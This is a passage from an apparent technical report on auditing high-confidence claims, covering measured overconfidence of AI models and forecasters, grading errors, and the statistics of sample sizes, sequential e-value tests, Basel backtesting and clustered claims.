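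When people act on the ratio between probabilities, precision matters most for very small ones, but average accuracy hardly reflects this. On the squared-error score that the tournament used, rounding a correct forecast of 35 percent to 50 percent worsens the score by 0.0225 points on average. Rounding a correct 0.1 percent to 3 percent worsens it by only 0.0008, even though it makes the event seem 30 times as likely. Verbal scales can hide such differences too. Under US intelligence guidance from 2015, "almost certain" covers 95 to 99 percent, so the stated error rate can range fivefold, from 1 to 5 percent.

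The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides some evidence about low probabilities. Its participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

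That was a bad miss, but events given a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen to calibrated forecasters too. Among 40 independent questions with that probability, the chance of at least one such surprise is about 61 percent. To judge the forecasters, an auditor would need the error ratio for all their low-probability forecasts. The questions are also not independent, because unexpectedly fast AI progress would produce surprises on several of them at once.

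The tournament's best-known forecasts are even harder to check. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median expert at 6 percent. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions settled by then, so their records give little reason to prefer either figure.

### AI models answering document questions

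Among recent audits of AI models, Sánchez gives unusually complete counts. Six models answered each of 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents three times, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models received only the documents that contained the answer in the "clean" condition, and received them mixed with many irrelevant ones in the "buried" condition.

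The table covers answers given with a confidence of 90 or more. The expected errors follow from each model's mean stated confidence.

| Model | Answers (clean) | Mean confidence | Share right | Expected errors | Observed errors | Error ratio, clean | Error ratio, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 5.3 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4% | 95.2% | 5.9 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
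| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 5.1 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6% | 85.6% | 2.5 | 15 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% | 1.8 | 21 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 122 | 99.9% | 85.2% | 0.1 | 18 | about 150 | 20 |

Three models were close to calibrated on the clean documents, with a mean confidence of about 94 or 95 percent. The other three gave higher confidence and were wrong about three times as often. GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90 percent confidence for every answer on the clean documents. Over both conditions, it gave about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. The ratio of 150 for Gemini-3.1-Pro is very imprecise because a mean confidence that rounds to 99.9 percent could mean anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.18 expected errors.

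Fable 5's good result is based on five errors in 97 answers. Even if the answers were independent, that count would be compatible with an actual error rate twice the stated one. The answers were not independent, because each question appeared up to three times.

The figures also depend on the grader, a program that searched the model's answer for the expected answer. It sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez added a few such equivalents, 46 answers changed from wrong to right, about one in six of those marked wrong. Sánchez treats this as a diagnostic check, not a correction, because a more lenient rule can also accept wrong answers.

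Two of the 41 questions were defective. Answers to a third question had to include a detail it had not asked for, and only 12 of 36 passed. All 12 came from three models that happened to include the detail, so the fault created a difference between models that was unrelated to their knowledge.

Grading mistakes matter most for confident answers. In the buried condition, stated confidence was at least 80 for 72 percent of the models' wrong answers, but this fell to about 50 percent under a provisional regrading. Many apparent cases of confident error may therefore have been right answers. The broad finding about GPT-5.6-sol would hold after a large correction, since its error ratio would still be above five if half its errors on clean documents were grading mistakes. The finding that Fable 5 is close to calibrated is less secure, because changing the grades of two or three answers would alter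 it noticeably.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem on a trivia test, where the grader rejected "Hazell" because the reference answer was "James Hazell". Correcting such mistakes raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four percentage points. In an audit of claims made with 99.9 percent confidence, a grader that wrongly rejected 3 percent of right answers would make a perfectly calibrated claimant appear overconfident by a factor of about 30.

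### AI models forecasting events

Forecasting questions have clearer answers once the events have happened, and a model cannot have memorised those answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. Five models forecast 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered yes or no and gave a number from 0 to 100.

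| Model | Forecasts in the 90–100 bin | Share of those questions resolved "yes" | Share of answers wrong above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 30.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 104 | 33.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61 | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 46.2% | 32.4% |

Nel's paper mistakenly presents the third column as accuracy and concludes that GPT-5.2-XHigh did worse than chance when most confident. For that model, the answers the paper treats as correct add up to 121 across all the bins, which is the number of questions that resolved "yes". The model answered 196 questions correctly.

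The mistake probably arose from ambiguity about what the confidence number meant. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh gave at least 50 on 299 of the 300 questions, yet it answered "no" to 231 of them, so it was evidently stating its confidence in whichever answer it gave. An auditor can catch errors like this by checking a few dozen replies for consistency before computing any scores.

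The last column is more useful because it shows whether the answer itself was right. Stated confidence in this range averaged about 95 percent, so roughly 5 percent of the answers should have been wrong. The actual error rates were about two to seven times that, which is clear overconfidence, though much milder than the published accuracy figures suggest.

### Differences between models and tasks

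Not every model is overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times each on 200 new multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25 percent, the level of a blind guess, or between 80 and 100 percent.

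The best models had average squared errors of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence. These averages cover all confidence levels, so a model with a good score could still be overconfident in its few near-certain answers.

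A model's high confidence may reflect a general habit rather than knowledge of the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the age of a text's author. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so on this narrow task a confidence figure mostly indicated which model had produced it. An auditor should therefore not pool claims from several models or apply one model's error ratio to another.

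Some tasks produce very few near-certain claims to audit. The main analysis by Khaitan and colleagues covered 87 open mathematical conjectures. The model gave only one of them a probability of at least 0.9, and it failed to resolve that one. It resolved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave probabilities of 0.8 to 0.89. The study is good evidence of overconfidence in the middle of the scale, but a single failure is almost no evidence about the model's calibration at 0.9 or above.

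### Training and confident errors

Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant, may be one source of overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models from five families before and after this stage on the same 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. Before post-training, each model made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors. Afterwards, the number was 10 to 35 times as high, reaching 2,061 for Qwen3-14B.

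These counts are errors per question asked, not per confident answer, so they do not give an error rate at high confidence. A model that became more confident about everything would make more high-confidence errors even if it was right more often. But calibration did get worse overall, and in one model the expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

Developers can also train models to state better probabilities, but this may not teach a model to notice its confident errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined whether it does in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

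Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts everything on one option. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

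On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model reliably chose the same wrong option on many of the medical questions, and its confidence in those answers was far too high. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine.

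So training improved calibration on average but did not teach the models to recognise their most confident errors on unfamiliar topics. An auditor assessing a model's medical claims should not rely on its good calibration on arithmetic. Repeating a question will not expose these errors either, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. The models in this study were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that check their work might do better.

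### Claims at 99 percent and above

Most audits of AI models group all answers given with 90 to 100 percent confidence into one bin, which usually holds between 20 and about 120 answers. That many answers can reveal gross overconfidence, as with GPT-5.6-sol, but such a wide bin can hide errors among the answers given with confidence close to 100 percent.

Few audits report a separate count for claims at 99 percent or more. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does so for Laya, a specialised model that chooses from a list of options. On questions with 11 or more options, Laya gave 184 answers with a confidence of at least 0.99, and 82.1 percent of them were right. It made 33 errors where fewer than two were expected, an error ratio of at least 18. A standard repair, which adjusts all confidences with a single parameter, lowered the average confidence for these answers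 to 0.83, close to the share that were right, but did not correct any of the errors.

Dai and Wang similarly found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79 percent of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100. In both cases the overconfidence is so large that an auditor can detect it without a precise estimate of the error rate.

Audits of this size could not confirm that even a much better model was calibrated at 99.9 percent. If GPT-5.6-sol had answered all 123 clean questions correctly, and the answers had been independent, the upper 95 percent bound on its error rate would still have been 2.4 percent, 24 times the 0.1 percent implied by 99.9 percent confidence.

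## How many claims must be checked

The calculation that gives the bound of 2.4 percent for 123 faultless answers also shows how many claims an auditor must check. That number depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

The calculations below assume that the auditor draws the claims at random, that the claims are independent, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Related claims and grading errors, which the next section covers, make every audit weaker than these figures suggest.

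### Samples with few or no errors

Suppose a fraction e of a source's claims are false. Each claim in the sample is then true with probability 1 − e, and all n of them are true with probability (1 − e)^n. The zero-error bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). The numerator is −2.996, and for small e the denominator is close to −e, so n is about 3/e. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

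Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, explains the rule for election auditors. They should examine enough items to expect three bad ones if bad items occur at the rate they want to detect. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no bad items only about 5 percent of the time. For 99 percent assurance, the sample must be large enough to expect 4.6 bad items.

| Stated confidence | Error rate to rule out | Error-free checks for 95% assurance | Error-free checks for 99% assurance |
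|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Each additional nine in the claimed probability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of claims to check by ten. Showing that software fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

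The size of the claim population hardly affects the number of checks needed unless the sample is a large part of it. For small populations, Rivest gives a corrected sample size of about N × (1 − exp(−3/b)) to detect b or more false claims among N. If an assistant made only 1,000 claims at 99 percent, ruling out ten or more false ones takes 258 checks instead of 299. If it made 1,000 claims at 99.9 percent, a single false one matches the stated rate, and the auditor has to check 950 claims for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

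If the sample contains errors, the same kind of calculation gives a higher bound.

| Errors found | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Claims needed to show a rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 773 |

The auditor has to choose one row of this table in advance. Suppose the auditor plans to check 299 claims, finds one error and then extends the sample to 473, as if that had been the plan. A source with an error rate of exactly 1 percent then has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

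### Why calibrated sources fail the zero-error test

A perfectly calibrated source that states 99 percent confidence will usually fail the 299-claim test. It errs 1 percent of the time, so on average three of its 299 claims are false, and it passes only 5 percent of the time. An auditor who treated failure as evidence of overconfidence would wrongly accuse 19 out of 20 such sources.

The 299-claim test is meant to show that a source's error rate is at most 1 percent, so a source exactly at that limit passes only about 5 percent of the time. To pass 80 percent of the time, a source needs an error rate of about 0.075 percent, roughly one-thirteenth of the rate it states. Good sources pass more often if the auditor checks more claims and allows a few errors. A source with an error rate of 0.3 percent passes the 299-claim test 41 percent of the time, but it passes 80 percent of the time if the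 auditor checks 773 claims and allows up to three errors. A source at exactly 1 percent still passes this larger test only about 5 percent of the time.

To test the stated 99 percent itself, the auditor should instead report overconfidence only when there are clearly more errors than expected.

### Power to detect overconfidence

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 claims, each made with 99 percent confidence. A calibrated source would make ten errors on average, but chance often produces 12 or 13. If the auditor reports overconfidence at 16 or more errors, they will wrongly flag a calibrated source about 5 percent of the time. A source with a 2 percent error rate makes 20 errors on average, and the auditor will catch it about 85 percent of the time.

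The next table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes. In each row, the auditor uses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 5 percent.

| Claims checked at 99% | Expected errors | Report overconfidence at | False alarms | Caught if actual rate is 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 errors | 2% | 6% | 14% | 35% | 74% |
| 300 | 3 | 7 errors | 3% | 17% | 39% | 80% | 99% |
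| 1,000 | 10 | 16 errors | 5% | 43% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40 errors | 5% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

These probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected number of errors. The auditor can therefore use the same thresholds for 99.9 percent claims as for 99 percent claims by checking ten times as many, and for 99.99 percent claims by checking a hundred times as many. Detecting a doubled error rate takes about 1,000 claims at 99 percent, 10,000 at 99.9 percent and 100,000 at 99.99 percent.

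Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect. Suppose a source states 99 percent but is wrong 10 percent of the time. An auditor who checks 30 claims and reports overconfidence if two or more are wrong will catch it 82 percent of the time, but will also wrongly flag about 4 percent of calibrated sources. Thirty claims are still enough if the source states 99.99 percent with the same error rate, because the chance of finding two or more errors depends on how often the source is actually wrong.

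The lower the stated error rate, the more claims an auditor must check to confirm calibration. For claims stated with 99 percent confidence, a sample of 2,000 with between 16 and 29 errors shows that the actual error rate is within a factor of two of the stated one. A perfectly calibrated source would produce a count in that range 82 percent of the time. The auditor needs 20,000 claims at 99.9 percent confidence and 200,000 at 99.99 percent.

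### Precision and the number of errors

Some auditors want to measure the error rate and not just test it. The precision of that measurement depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. When k errors are expected, the actual number varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about √k. Relative to k, this is 1/√k, so about 95 percent of samples give a rate within 1.96/√k of the right one. For a margin of 20 percent, the auditor needs

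1.96 / √k = 0.2, so k = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

At a 1 percent error rate, 96 errors take about 9,600 claims.

| Margin around the error rate | Errors needed | Claims if 1% are false | Claims if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 38,400 | 384,000 |

Finding 30 errors in 300 claims gives about the same relative precision for the error rate as finding 30 errors in 30,000 claims. Measuring the error rate of a bad source to a given relative precision therefore takes fewer checks. A source that errs 10 percent of the time will yield 96 errors in about 960 claims.

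Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test models that predict a patient's risk. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, base one of their sample-size calculations on the ratio of observed to expected events, which is the error ratio under another name. For an event with a 1 percent rate and a margin of 20 percent, their formula gives about 9,500 patients. (It is slightly below 9,600 because it does not treat the event as vanishingly rare.)

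To illustrate the effect of small samples, Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients. For patients whose predicted risk was between 0 and 5 percent, estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30 percent across the studies. Older rules of thumb call for at least 100 events to measure calibration, and 200 to draw a whole calibration curve. Riley and colleagues regard these as starting points, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. For well-calibrated claims made with 99.9 percent confidence, collecting even 100 errors would take about 100,000 claims.

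Kim and colleagues reach a similar number for AI systems. They calculate that an evaluator needs about ten million random queries to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Those queries would produce about 100 failures.

### The Basel rule for banks

Bank supervisors have applied a rule of this kind to 99 percent forecasts since the 1990s. It comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision. Banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they need for trading must forecast, every day, a loss that they should exceed on only 1 percent of days. The supervisor counts the days with larger losses, called "exceptions", over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in that time.

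The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (which the current rules call amber), and ten or more in the red zone. The committee also published the probabilities behind these limits, and its current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* repeats them. They give the following chances for models of different quality:

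| Days the model actually covers | Error ratio | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 2 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 3 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 4 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the stated error rate still falls in the green zone 44 percent of the time. The committee acknowledged that no single threshold would give both a low chance of rejecting an accurate model and a low chance of accepting all the inaccurate ones that matter. With only 2.5 expected exceptions, no better rule was available, and a longer record would have meant judging banks partly on out-of-date models.

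The committee uses the yellow zone to handle this uncertainty. The supervisor normally raises the bank's capital requirement by an amount that grows with the number of exceptions, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the 1996 version, the multiplier used to set the requirement rose from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85 in the yellow zone, and to 4 in the red zone. The current *Internal models approach* uses 1.5 for green, 1.7 to 1.92 for amber and 2 for red. An auditor of AI claims could similarly report "inconclusive" for a middle range of error counts and ask the developer for more evidence.

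Two details of the rule are also useful outside banking. If the loss or the forecast for a day is missing, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The 1996 document also covers sudden market changes, which can cause many exceptions at once. Because these exceptions share a cause, ten of them might not deserve the same response as ten separate failures, but the committee wanted supervisors to accept this excuse only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

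The 1996 rules have banks count exceptions every quarter, which gives an accurate model many opportunities to leave the green zone by chance. Even if banks counted only once a year, over separate periods, an accurate model would have a 68 percent probability of leaving the zone at least once in ten years. That many false alarms is tolerable when the first consequence is a conversation with the supervisor, but it would be a serious flaw in an audit that reached its verdict the first time a limit was crossed.

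### Stopping early

Auditors have good reason to look at results before the sample is complete, since checking another 950 claims wastes money if the first 50 include eight errors. But a significance test designed for a single look at the data is not valid if the auditor looks repeatedly. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a scientist who recalculates an ordinary p-value as data arrive and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. With most standard tests and no limit on the sample size, the scientist is certain to get such a p-value eventually, even if there is no effect. An auditor who used this method would therefore end up judging every calibrated source to be miscalibrated.

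E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed e-values for testing weather forecasts. In the simplest case, the e-value compares how well two hypotheses predicted what happened. Suppose a source states 99 percent confidence and the auditor suspects that the actual error rate is 3 percent. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each claim:

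- If the claim is true, multiply the score by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.
- If the claim is false, multiply the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3.

The auditor rejects the stated 1 percent if the score ever reaches 20.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the source at fair odds. If the source is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) + 0.01 × 3 = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, and no rule for when to stop can produce an average gain. If a gambler who started with 1 and could not go into debt had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, stopping at 20 would yield more than 1 on average, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the auditor checks the score. This bound is known as Ville's inequality. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent, the auditor would use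 a threshold of 100.

In practice, the auditor rejects when errors come early enough:

| Errors so far | Reject if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17 claims |
| 4 | 72 claims |
| 5 | 127 claims |
| 10 | 401 claims |
| 20 | 949 claims |

Because this test lets the auditor stop at any time, it requires 21 errors to reject after 1,000 claims, compared with 16 in the test with a single look.

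How long the audit lasts depends on how fast the score grows. The average change in its logarithm per claim, for an actual error rate p, is

p × ln 3 + (1 − p) × ln(0.97/0.99)

The logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.0132 per claim if the actual error rate p is 3 percent, and by 0.0020 if it is 2 percent. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) shows that the expected number of observations is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth rate. The threshold here is 20, and ln 20 is about 3, so the formula gives about 230 claims at 3 percent and about 1,500 at 2 percent. The real averages are about an eighth higher, near 260 and 1,700, because the score triples with each error and usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

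The choice of rival rate strongly affects how many claims must be checked. With a rival of 3 percent, the score tends to shrink whenever the actual rate is below about 1.8 percent, so an auditor will probably never catch a source that errs 1.5 percent of the time. A rival of 2 percent, which doubles the score at each error, cuts the expected number of claims for a source that errs 2 percent of the time from about 1,500 to about 770. For a 3 percent source, it raises the number only from about 230 to about 270. The lower rival is therefore better for an auditor who cares about a doubled error rate. The auditor can also change the rival during the audit, as long as each new value is fixed before the next claim is graded. Arnold and colleagues do this by estimating the rival from the earlier observations.

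So far, the auditor can use the test only to show that a source is miscalibrated. To be able to clear a source as well, the auditor can add a lower limit and stop when the score falls to 0.05. This is the sequential test that Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. A calibrated source reaches the lower limit after about 325 claims on average, and a source with a 3 percent error rate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching it. A test with a fixed sample size and the same limits on both kinds of mistake would need roughly 530 claims. Ramdas and Wang found a similar saving when they compared a fair coin with one that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The fixed test needed 280 tosses, and Wald's test needed about 139 on average. But reaching the lower limit shows only that 1 percent fits the data much better than 3 percent, so the actual rate could still be 1.5 percent.

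The method also works when claims have different stated confidences. If the rival hypothesis is that every error rate is three times the stated one, a false claim still multiplies the score by 3, and a true claim made at 99.9 percent multiplies it by 0.997/0.999. If the money runs out, a second auditor can later continue from the first one's score. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) uses e-values to test which of two forecasters gives better probabilities for the same yes-or-no events.

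The argument about fair bets requires the auditor to learn each outcome before the source makes the next claim. Forecasts that overlap in time violate this requirement. If a source forecasts inflation a year ahead every quarter, several forecasts are always unresolved at once, and one surprise can make them all wrong. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) notes that multiplying the e-values is not valid in this case. One correction restores validity but severely weakens the test.

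### Using prior knowledge

A Bayesian could object that these sample sizes are for an auditor who knows nothing about the source in advance. Auditors usually know something, and if they use it to assign a prior probability to each possible error rate, they might need to check far fewer claims.

The number of claims an auditor must check depends on the probabilities the auditor assigns to different error rates beforehand. If every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is considered equally likely, 298 error-free claims give a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent, one fewer than the zero-error bound requires. A stronger prior belief that errors are rare reduces the number further. Suppose an auditor is 90 percent sure that the error rate is at most 0.1 percent and assumes nothing else about it. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 90 percent chance that the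 rate is exactly 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is just above 1 percent. Even then, 83 error-free claims raise the probability that the rate is at most 1 percent to 95 percent. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists this kind of reasoning, conservative inference from incomplete prior knowledge, among the established methods of software reliability.

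The calculation is correct, but the auditor has to justify the 90 percent. The record in the previous section offers little support for it, since many sources that claimed certainty or near certainty were wrong at least 10 percent of the time. And when data are scarce, two reasonable auditors can reach very different conclusions. Suppose both consider three possible error rates for a source that states 99.9 percent, and the source then makes no errors:

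| Auditor | Starting probabilities for rates of 0.1%, 1% and 15% | Probability of 0.1% after 30 claims | After 300 claims | After 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33%, 33%, 33% | 56% | 94% | over 99% |
| Sceptical | 5%, 90%, 5% | 7% | 46% | over 99% |

After 30 claims, both auditors have almost ruled out the 15 percent rate, but they still disagree about whether the source is calibrated or errs ten times too often, and only the larger sample settles that. Even 1,000 error-free claims would not settle whether the error rate is 0.1 or 0.2 percent, because that result is only 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate. An auditor who claims to know which rate is right after such a sample is relying mostly on prior belief. Auditors should therefore publish the number of claims and errors, so that readers with other prior beliefs can draw their own conclusions.

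The number of fixed errors, which developers may cite, is weak evidence of a low error rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. An earlier audit of the same system is better evidence, but Zhao warns that a change in the software or in how people use it can invalidate the old results.

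Prior knowledge is most valuable when it comes from proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers programs for which mathematical reasoning rules out failure on most inputs. If the remaining inputs make up a share w of use and fail at a rate r, the overall failure rate is w × r. Suppose the target is one failure in a billion runs and a proof covers all but a millionth of use. The remaining inputs may then fail up to one time in 1,000, so about 3,000 error-free runs on those inputs are enough, instead of three billion on all inputs. The same approach works for some claims. Suppose a program can verify 90 percent of an assistant's claims exactly, such as calculations, and finds no errors. The auditor then has to sample only the other 10 percent. To show that the overall error rate is at most 0.1 percent, the auditor has to show that the rate in that remainder is at most 1 percent, which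 takes 299 error-free checks instead of 2,995.

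## Drawing the sample and grading it

The sample sizes in the previous section are too small for most real audits, because claims from the same document are often false together and graders make mistakes.

### Related claims

If an assistant has the wrong maximum dose for a drug and repeats it in 20 answers, an auditor who checks all 20 will find 20 errors that all come from one mistake. Twenty correct answers about one drug would likewise reveal little about other drugs. Statisticians call a group of related claims like these a cluster.

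To see how much information clustering costs, count each false claim as 1 and each true claim as 0. Let v be the variance of one claim, and r the correlation between any two claims in the same cluster. The number of errors in a cluster of m claims then has the variance

m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v = m × v × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the claims were independent, the variance would be m × v. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of claims by it gives the effective sample size. For 1,000 claims from 50 documents, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the effective sample size is about 345.

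| Documents | Claims from each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 714 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |

When errors are rare, even a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same document means strong clustering. If one claim in a document is false, the chance that another is also false is e + (1 − e)r, where e is the overall error rate and r is the correlation. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and a correlation of 0.1, that chance is about 10 percent, a hundred times the overall rate.

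Clustering weakens both kinds of conclusion. If all 1,000 claims from the 50 documents are true, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.9 percent instead of 0.3. Reporting overconfidence at 16 or more errors in 1,000 claims made at 99 percent wrongly flags about 5 percent of calibrated sources when claims are independent, but roughly 15 percent under a standard model of clustering.

The remedy is to take fewer claims from more documents. If the correlation r is 0.1, claims from the same 50 documents can't provide more information than 500 independent claims, however many are checked. But if opening a new document takes as long as checking ten claims, the most efficient number of claims per document is √(10 × (1 − r)/r), or about nine. The auditor should also pick documents with a probability proportional to the number of claims they contain, because giving every document the same chance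 would overrepresent claims in short documents.

Auditors should define the clusters before grading, for example by document, prompt or subject. Repeated runs of one question, like the three runs in Sánchez's audit, also form a cluster. After grading, they can check whether the errors bunch together. Ten independent errors would typically fall in about nine of the 50 documents, but at a correlation of 0.1 they would fall in about five.

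Some clusters extend across documents. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined 20,986 questions from seven AI benchmarks and found that mistakes in older question sets reappeared in newer ones, sometimes in many generated variants. An auditor should therefore trace each error to its cause and look for the same cause elsewhere in the sample.

Resampling whole documents can produce an interval that accounts for clustering. If the sample has 50 documents, a computer draws 50 from it, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method, with 82 scientific papers as the clusters and 10,000 repetitions. Each repetition also redraws the grader's measured accuracy, so the interval includes uncertainty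 about the grading.

Resampling fails when the sample contains no errors, because every resample then has an error rate of zero. The auditor has to take a value of r from an earlier audit or assume the worst case, in which each document's claims are either all true or all false. Under the worst-case assumption, 50 error-free documents count as only 50 claims, and the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8 percent.

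### Graders that make mistakes

Let a be the chance that the grader marks a true claim false, and b the chance that it passes a false one. A share e of the claims are false, and the grader flags 1 − b of them. The remaining 1 − e are true, and it wrongly flags a of those. Together this gives

observed error rate = e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a

For a calibrated source that states 99.9 percent, e is 0.001. If a is 0.01 and b is zero, the observed error rate is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011. This is eleven times the true rate, so the source looks overconfident. Raising b to 0.1 lowers the observed rate only slightly, from 0.0110 to 0.0109.

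Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate how often users see content that breaks the platform's rules. If 0.1 percent of views involve such content, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest produces about as many false alarms as real detections. They therefore tune their grading model mainly to avoid false alarms.

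Suppose a grader marks a fraction a of correct claims as wrong and a fraction b of wrong claims as correct. Grading mistakes then make a source look worse than it is whenever its actual error rate is below a/(a + b). In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, so the threshold is an error rate of 25 percent. Near-certain claims will usually have an error rate far below that.

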